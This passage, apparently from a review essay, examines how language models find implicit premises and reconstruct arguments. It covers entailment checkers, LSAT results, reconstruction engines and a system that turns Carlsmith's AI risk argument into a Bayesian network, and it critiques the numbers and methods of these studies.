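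Feng and Hunter did include unhelpful chains, but they had told the model to end these with something neutral or contrary to the claim. The checker could therefore reject a chain because of its ending, without noticing a weak link. Even so, it had trouble telling whether a claim followed. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the checker's verdicts of one kind that were right with the share of the items of that kind that it found. With three-step chains, half of them helpful, the best F1 score for recognising that a claim follows was 0.67 on the stories and 0.58 on the debate arguments. A checker that accepted everything would also get 0.67. The scores for recognising that a claim doesn't follow were better, at 0.75 and 0.72, where a checker that rejected everything would get 0.67.

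Feng and Hunter write that their experiments compare fixed candidates and don't test unrestricted generation of premises. The results therefore don't show how often a model writing its own premises would find the one an argument depends on.

### When the model already knows the answer

In August, Feng and Hunter's *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) moved to a harder collection of 112 short argumentative texts, in which experts had marked which statements support or attack which others. They drew 420 pairs of statements from it. The first statement supports the second in a third of the pairs, contradicts it in another third, and is unrelated to it in the rest, so guessing would get a third of them right.

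This time they told the model in advance whether the claim followed from the premise or conflicted with it, and asked for either one step or six. With no added premise, the checker identified the relation in at most about 42.6% of cases. A single premise written to establish the relation on its own raised the best result to 51.2%. With the longer chains, accuracy rose to 55.5% at four steps, only about four points higher than with the single premise, and fell slightly at five.

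All of the gain came from pairs where the model had been told the answer. It wrote nothing for unrelated pairs, and the checker kept recognising 63% of those. A model told that a claim follows or conflicts will write steps that lead to that answer, so the checker partly recovers what the researchers had told the model. Telling the model was reasonable, because the researchers wanted to explain a relation that people had already identified. Human analysts also know the conclusion before they look for the missing premise. But the result can't show whether a model would notice that an argument simply fails.

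Feng and Hunter always discarded the sixth step because it very often repeated the claim. They were right to do so, because a restated claim passes any entailment test as trivially as a bridging conditional does.

One of their examples shows what the remaining steps can look like. The premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the claim is that landfills are bad for handling our trash. When they asked for one premise, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. The five steps they kept from its longer answer were:

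1. Odour indicates poor waste decomposition.
2. Decomposition releases harmful gases.
3. These gases pollute the surrounding air.
4. Air pollution harms human health.
5. Health hazards show inadequate waste management.

Each step repeats a word from the one before, so the argument reads smoothly, but several steps are doubtful. Waste can smell while decomposing normally. The second step is about decomposition in general, so it doesn't use the claim that the decomposition was poor. The fourth is true of air pollution in general but doesn't show that landfill gases reach harmful levels. Even a well-managed site could pose some health hazard. If the fifth step were true, it might only be a reason to manage landfills better.

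The chain probably isn't faithful to what the arguer meant either. Someone who complains about the smell of landfills most likely means that the smell is unpleasant, which is much closer to the single premise. The longer chains still scored higher on average, although every extra link is another claim that could be false.

### Ranking two completions

A checker that only accepts or rejects premises can't be used to choose between two that get the same verdict. In *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) found that the earlier checker gave both premises the same verdict on 86.71% of the 444 test items from the 2018 task, and picked the right one on only 7.43%.

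The new method scores each premise by how much conflict arises when the solver has to make the claim true, and by how much of the claim the premises already support. Because it's often unclear which parts of two sentences correspond, the method samples 100 ways of linking them and averages the results. This cut ties to 6.87% and raised correct choices to 50.90%. If ties count as half right, accuracy rises from 50.79% for the old checker to 54.34%, which is still close to guessing.

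An off-the-shelf classifier did much better, scoring 70.05%. It reads the reason and one of the premises and estimates whether the claim follows, without using logical formulas. It also beat the new method on the other four tasks in the study. Some of its success may come from word cues, because the test used the original items, not the balanced version that Niven and Kao recommended. Feng and Bikakis point out that their method records how it reached each decision. This makes mistakes easier to find, but the record has little value by itself when the decisions are nearly random.

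### Necessary assumptions in admission tests

These checkers look for premises that are enough to support the conclusion. Necessary-assumption questions, a standard type on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) in the United States, instead ask which of five statements an argument requires. The landfill chain would do badly by that standard because the argument doesn't depend on the steps about health. Someone can think landfills are bad because they stink, even if the gases are harmless.

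Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the April 2025 LSAT, which came out after their training data ended. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly, including the 50 on logical reasoning. On 633 logical-reasoning questions from ten earlier tests, which the models might have seen in training, the five strongest models answered between 97.8% and 99.1% correctly, while two much smaller models scored 54% and 57%.

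Ku groups all the logical-reasoning questions together, so there is no separate score for questions about necessary assumptions. But each of the five strongest models missed at most 14 of the 633 questions, so they almost certainly did well on this type unless it was rare. One example argument had a gap between playing cards and paper currency, and DeepSeek-R1 identified the assumption that closes it. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning missed the gap and chose an irrelevant statement about whether playing cards were available in Massachusetts before 1690. Its reasoning had the same format as DeepSeek-R1's, so a long, orderly explanation doesn't guarantee that a model has found the right premise.

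The models' reasoning seems to matter. When Ku switched it off in the two models that allowed this, accuracy fell by up to eight points, mostly on logical reasoning. Shuffling the answers made no meaningful difference, so the models weren't relying on where the right answer tends to appear. But shuffling can't rule out that they used clues in the answers' wording, which had helped BERT.

Other exam results are less impressive. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models scored 81% to 90% on four-option argument analysis questions, where people averaged 85%. On a subset of especially hard problems, every model scored below 40%. About a third of the problems in that subset involved reasoning to the best explanation, which is close to what Chakrabarty and colleagues thought most missing premises require. *DivLogicEval* (2025) cautions that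 exam questions mix logic with common sense, so it's unclear which has improved when scores rise. This matters less here because finding a missing premise usually takes both.

A perfect score on these questions shows only that a model can recognise a missing premise listed alongside four wrong answers. Writers on AI risk appealed to the coherence argument for years before Thornley pointed out that it leaves out the completeness axiom. Many of those writers would probably have picked completeness if it had been one of five options.

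## Language models asked to reconstruct a whole argument

To reconstruct a real argument, a language model has to identify the conclusion, the statements that support it and the unstated premises that connect them, without a list of possible premises to choose from. The text may run for pages, mix its premises with examples and rhetoric, and never state its conclusion exactly.

### Drafting, checking and drafting again

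Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, wanted to detect reviews of AI papers that criticise them for something untrue. A reviewer may rely on a false claim without writing it down, so they needed a way to bring out every premise of a criticism before checking any of them. Simply asking a model for a reconstruction mostly failed, even when the model had detailed instructions and the whole paper. They therefore built an engine that works in a loop:

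1. A language model drafts a list of premises and a conclusion.
2. The model translates the draft into logical formulas, and a solver tests whether the premises guarantee the conclusion.
3. If they don't, or if the proof is circular, the model learns this and writes another draft.
4. If they do, the model translates the formulas back into English, which makes the wording more exact, and then judges whether the result is faithful to the original.
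5. If the result isn't faithful, the model gets the reasons and goes back to the first step. The loop stops after ten rounds even if no draft has passed both tests.

When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote and judged the reconstructions, every one was valid. Graduate students in AI rated the reconstructions for faithfulness and gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5, where 4 meant faithful apart from one or two minor changes. The students had chosen papers close to their own research, so they were in a good position to tell what a reviewer meant.

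Models were much worse at judging whether a criticism was misinformed. Their agreement with the students was only 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did better judging each premise separately than judging a whole criticism at once, which is some evidence that reconstruction helps.

Ryu and colleagues noticed that many of the added premises were conditionals that made the argument valid but were trivially true. They asked the students to rate how trivial each premise was, so that trivial ones would not count toward a criticism's overall score. This makes sense for peer review, where people usually dispute what a paper did. Almost everyone would agree that if a paper omits an important comparison, its evidence is weaker. But in arguments about AI risk, people often dispute the conditional itself.

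### A version for any subject

The engine for peer reviews treated every argument as a deduction without fallacies, so it tended to distort arguments that generalised from examples into strict proofs. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the engine to handle arguments of any kind. The model now looks for fallacies before drafting, and its instructions explain how to set out generalisations, analogies and inferences to the best explanation. The solver deletes premises that no proof of the conclusion uses. The model also answers three questions about faithfulness instead of one general question: whether the premises are accurate, whether any essential ones are missing, and whether any are unnecessary.

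A dataset built with the engine contains 3,175 arguments and their reconstructions. About 43% of the arguments come from human writing, including debating handbooks, the website ProCon and a New York Times column. Language models wrote the rest. The arguments average 270 words, and the reconstructions average eight premises, about 41% of them implicit.

The table compares the engine with models that got one prompt and no feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran both versions of the engine and, as a separate judge, picked the more faithful of two reconstructions of the same argument. The last column shows how often each method beat the general engine, excluding ties.

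| Method | Valid reconstructions | Comparisons won against the general engine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 39.2% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Engine for peer reviews | 100% | 21.4% |
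| General engine | 100% | not applicable |

The general engine was clearly more faithful than its predecessor and the two open models at the top of the table, but it had almost no advantage over GPT-5.2 and Claude. The validity figures are consistent with a sample of 120 arguments, and with so few comparisons, win rates between 44% and 49% are hard to distinguish from an even split. By this judge's ratings, simply asking a strong model produces a reconstruction nearly as faithful as the engine's.

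A human expert checked both parts of the automatic scoring. Of 209 translations into logic, 207 were correct. The expert also agreed with 89.5% of the judge's decisions about faithfulness, in a sample that compared the general engine with its predecessor, another version of itself and Claude. That agreement is good, but an error rate of about one in ten matters when two methods have similar scores. The judge might also have favoured the engine's output because the same model was used for both.

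Without any check on faithfulness, the engine won only 25.3% of comparisons with the full version. Adding a single broad question about faithfulness raised this to 38.2%. Leaving out just one of the three narrower questions made little difference, with win rates from 45.9% to 48.6%. So most of the benefit seems to come from repeatedly criticizing drafts, and the exact list of criteria matters less.

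The search for fallacies helped most with arguments whose logical form is faulty. On these, the engine won 74% of comparisons with a version that lacked the search. One such argument says that cultures would disagree widely about morality if there were no objective moral absolutes, that they do disagree widely, and that there are therefore no such absolutes. The engine's reconstruction leaves this argument invalid, since cultures might also disagree if absolutes existed but were hard to discover. But adding the premise that the absence of absolutes best explains the disagreement turns it into an inference to the best explanation. Whether the author made a mistake or left out a premise is therefore a matter of interpretation, and searching for fallacies first can settle that question before anyone has looked for the premise.

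### How the engine reaches 100%

A perfect validity score is little evidence of the engine's insight, because drafts that fail the solver's test go back for revision. The comparison with plain prompting is also uneven. The engine's instructions for the validity test tell the model to add any premise the proof still needs, but when Ryu and colleagues tested the single-prompt reconstructions, their instructions forbade adding or changing anything.

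A more basic reason not to be impressed is that a system could score 100% without understanding the subject at all, by always adding a bridging conditional. This is the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion, and the engine's guidelines add it to make a non-deductive argument valid.

The engine usually does better than one conditional for the whole argument, because it divides the reasoning into steps. One handbook passage opposes a ban on animal experiments because they led to the smallpox vaccine and the discovery of insulin. The engine adds two conditionals:

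1. If animal experiments have produced many breakthroughs that could not have come about in any other way, and animals share our basic biology, then animal experiments save human lives.
2. If animal experiments save human lives, we should not ban all animal testing.

This gives an opponent two places to disagree instead of one, but each conditional still leaves a more useful premise unstated. The first assumes that future research will need animals as much as past research did, which scientists could investigate. The second assumes that saving human lives justifies harming the animals, which is the subject of much of the public debate.

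The paper prints four valid reconstructions from the dataset, with 33 premises in total. Thirteen of these, or 39%, are conditionals that connect earlier premises to the next step. Across the whole dataset, a similar share of premises, 41%, are implicit. The four examples suggest that many of the implicit premises are conditionals of this kind, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

Another example shows how a check on faithfulness can make a premise less informative. The argument is that we allow contraception, abortion also prevents the development of a potential human being, and so we should allow abortion. The first draft added the general principle that preventing the development of a potential human being is the morally relevant property, and that if two practices share it and we allow one, we should allow the other. The check rejected this as too general because it would also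 cover celibacy. It also caught a real mistake in the translation, which had turned "we should allow abortion" into "we allow abortion".

The second draft replaced the principle with the premise that if abortion resembles contraception in the relevant way, because both stop a potential human being from developing, and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion too. The engine accepted this version. A critic could have tested the first draft on forced sterilisation, which also stops potential human beings from developing and which hardly anyone would allow, but the accepted premise covers no other practice to test it on. Anyone who thinks contraception is acceptable and abortion isn't will reject it immediately, without learning why the two sides disagree.

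The author probably didn't intend the general principle, as the check found. The same problem arose with the premise that nobody should do anything that carries a risk to a baby. But a narrower premise can still be informative. One candidate is that people should be free to choose for themselves any practice that prevents the development of a potential human being. This excludes forced sterilisation, and a critic can still test it on late abortion, which many people who accept contraception would forbid. The engine's instructions instead recommend a conditional about the particular case, and warn against universal claims that go beyond what the author meant.

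The judge that compared the methods had a related instruction to mark down premises that fill a gap the original argument doesn't address. This keeps reconstructions from improving on the authors' arguments. But many people who made the coherence argument had overlooked the completeness axiom. Under these rules, a reconstruction that supplied the axiom could lose to one that left it out, even though only the first would show readers which premise to question.

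The engine's instructions also come in a version with sixty patterns of everyday argument, some of which are more informative than the general instructions. The pattern for an appeal to a witness, for example, has one premise that the witness was in a position to know and another that the witness is telling the truth, and one can investigate each separately. This version won 46.5% of comparisons with the general engine, so the comparisons showed no benefit, though nobody asked the judge how informative the premises were.

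Some evidence suggests that training on reconstructed arguments helps models recognise missing premises. Ryu and colleagues trained small models on their dataset of reconstructions and then on several other tasks, including the choice between two premises that BERT had solved through word cues. The training on reconstructions raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on that task from 86.5% to 90.8%. Reconstructions with a high share of implicit premises helped most. A model twice the size gained only one percentage point.

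Training on the dataset also showed that a model with a higher validity score can produce less faithful reconstructions. After training, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced valid reconstructions 95% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the ordinary Qwen3 model of that size. Yet the judge preferred the ordinary model's reconstructions in 64% of comparisons.

### Turning Carlsmith's argument into a network

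Researchers first mapped AI risk arguments by hand. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the debate's main hypotheses and disagreements and how they depend on each other. It extended an earlier diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. In his thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) set out to do similar work with language models. He estimates that formalising one argument by hand took experts 200 to 400 hours.

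Meyer's system, AMTAIR, turns a text into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. A language model first extracts the claims and arrows so that a person can correct them. The system then generates a question for each probability in the tables, and the model takes the answer from the text or estimates it.

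The two stages were a response to an early failure. According to the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the model's first attempt looked reasonable, but half the claims were subtly wrong and several arrows pointed backwards. Repeating the extraction gave a different structure.

The main test was Carlsmith's report. *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the system's design, describes the result as a network with 23 claims, 29 arrows and more than 100 questions about probabilities. Carlsmith's argument has six premises with one credence each, so the model must have estimated most of the answers. For example, when the incentives are strong, the network gives a 90% chance that people deploy a possibly misaligned system if it is deceptive and 75% if it isn't. Both figures are plausible, but neither is among Carlsmith's six credences.

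### Premises and numbers that changed on the way

*Context and Theoretical Foundations* summarises Carlsmith's argument twice, once in the main text and once in the footnotes. The two versions differ from each other and from his report.

| Carlsmith's report | Main text of the thesis | Footnotes of the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: 65% | Transformative AI this century: 80% | APS systems by 2070: 65% |
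| Incentives: 80% | AI systems pursue objectives in the world: 95% | Alignment difficulty: 40% |
| Alignment difficulty: 40% | Systems have incentives to seek power: 40% | Deployment despite misalignment: 70% |
| High-impact failures: 65% | Enough capability for an existential threat: 65% | Power-seeking behaviour: 65% |
| Disempowerment: 40% | Misaligned systems despite safety efforts: 50% | Disempowerment: 40% |
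| Catastrophe: 95% | Catastrophic outcomes from power-seeking: 65% | Existential catastrophe: 95% |
| Product: 5.1% | Product: 6.4% | Product: 4.5% |

The thesis gives the total as about 5% in both the main text and the footnotes. The footnotes stay fairly close to Carlsmith, but they omit his premise about incentives and add a separate one about deployment. The main text, which credits its list to the earlier mapping project, departs from his report much more. Five of the list's six numbers also appear in the report, but mostly for different claims. Carlsmith gives 95% to the claim that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, whereas the list gives 95% to the claim that AI systems will pursue objectives. The thesis mentions that several versions of the report exist with slightly different estimates, which could explain a changed number but not why a number is attached to a different claim.

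These differences would matter to anyone looking for cruxes. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed most about alignment difficulty and disempowerment, but the list in the main text has no separate premise about disempowerment. It also replaces his comparison between safe systems and attractive unsafe ones with a vaguer claim that some systems will be misaligned. Although the total looks about right, a reader who used the list to find out why Garfinkel and Kokotajlo disagree would miss much of the answer.

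The summaries are part of the thesis's background discussion, so they aren't evidence of how well the system extracts arguments. The excerpt from the network in *AMTAIR* is better evidence, and it has a problem of its own. It gives human disempowerment a probability of 20.8%, and catastrophe a probability of 95% if disempowerment happens and zero if it doesn't. The probability of catastrophe should then be

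0.208 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20

but the network states 5%. The figure of 20.8% is exactly the product of Carlsmith's first three credences (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40). It may therefore be the probability that people can build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so and find safe ones much harder to build, attached to the wrong claim. Using all of his first five credences gives disempowerment about 5.4%, which does lead to a total of 5%.

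The same chapter tests the system on a textbook example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. In the network, it rains 20% of the time, and the sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The sprinkler should therefore run 32.2% of the time overall, but the table lists that figure for wet grass and 44.8% for the sprinkler. The chapter nevertheless describes the values as coherent and plausible. Simple arithmetic would have caught both errors, but the thesis leaves automatic checks for such inconsistencies to a future version of the system.

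A reconstruction can also present estimated figures as the author's own. *AMTAIR* says that in Carlsmith's original model, the probability of deploying a misaligned system is 70%. It calculates that a safety certificate that cut this probability to 10–20% would lower the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%. But the 70% is not among Carlsmith's six credences. A policymaker who saw only the result would think it followed from Carlsmith's views.

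### Where a network hides a missing premise

Where a list of premises might have a gap, a Bayesian network has a probability. If an argument moves too quickly from power-seeking to disempowerment, the probability on the arrow between them takes the place of everything the author left out, such as whether defenders would have their own AI systems and whether governments would act in time. As with a bridging conditional, two people can give the arrow 40% and 5% without finding out which unstated assumption they disagree about.

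Networks do make assumptions of independence visible. If two claims have no common cause and no arrow or chain of arrows connects them, the network treats them as independent. A person looking at the diagram can ask whether Carlsmith believed this. But he may never have considered the question, in which case a language model that leaves out an arrow has attributed a premise to him.

The system's instructions tell the model to reveal the author's own causal picture, without evaluating or improving it. This is a sensible way to keep the result faithful, but it means the model isn't looking for what the argument needs. Meyer accepts that implicit reasoning is hard for the system. He adds in *Discussion* that failed extractions are often due to real ambiguity in the text. If that is right, running the extraction several times could help people find unclear passages. But different runs gave different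 structures in that first attempt, so one would have to rule out that the model was just erratic.

To check the system, Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic to extract the argument of another AI risk paper by hand. They worked independently for four to six hours each, while the system took less than two minutes. They agreed almost completely on the main claims and arrows, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The comparison supports separating structure from numbers, and shows that we can't expect a model to recover a probability that the text doesn't determine. It gives little evidence of how accurate the model is. *AMTAIR* leaves comprehensive validation to future work, and much of its results section describes what such tests would probably find.

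### Finding a gap or remembering one

Neither Ryu's group nor Meyer measured how often a model finds the premise that experts say an argument is missing. One could test this by giving a model well-known AI risk arguments and comparing the premises it finds with those identified in published criticism.

A high score on that test could be misleading. If a model says that the coherence argument assumes complete preferences, it may have worked this out from the text. But Thornley published the point in 2023 and people have discussed it online ever since, so the model's training data may well have included it. The same is true of the objections to Carlsmith's argument, since his reviewers' comments are public. Writers on AI risk often publish on forums, where the best criticism of an argument can appear on the same page as the argument. A model trained on such pages could learn which objection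 goes with which argument without being able to find a gap in a new one.

Scoring models against published criticism would also make the most famous gaps the easiest to get right, and it would count a real gap nobody had noticed as an error.

Ku's use of a law school exam that came out after the models' training data ended is one way round the problem. For AI risk, this would mean using new arguments whose gaps experts had identified but not yet published. Another way is to disguise a familiar argument. The coherence argument could become one about a museum:

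1. A museum that doesn't rank all its objects on a single scale can be led, through a series of exchanges, to a worse collection.
2. A well-run museum can't be led to a worse collection in this way.
3. Therefore, a well-run museum ranks all its objects on a single scale.

The museum version has the same gap as the original, because the museum might have no preference between a painting and a fossil, and still have none if the painting came with a better frame. Researchers could also write a repaired version, which states that the museum either prefers one of any two objects or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model reports this assumption as missing in 90% of its answers about the original argument, 40% about the museum version and 30% about the repaired version. Most of its success on the original would look like recall. Only about ten percentage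 points of its success on the museum version would reflect noticing the missing premise, because it reports the gap nearly as often when there isn't one.

A fall in the score wouldn't be conclusive, because the museum argument might be harder for other reasons. Researchers would need to test whether people who had never read about coherence arguments found both versions equally difficult. Experts also transfer criticisms from one argument to another, so a model that recognised the same gap in the museum argument would have done something useful even if it first learned about the gap from Thornley.

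Recall is enough for some purposes, such as teaching a newcomer the standard objections to Carlsmith, as long as the model reproduces them correctly. But someone who has just written a new argument needs a model that can find a gap nobody has discussed.

Recall can distort extraction too, since a model asked for Carlsmith's numbers might take them from a summary it saw in training instead of the report it was given. Researchers could check this by changing his credence in disempowerment from 40% to 20% throughout the report. If the model still put 40% in the network, it would be relying on memory.
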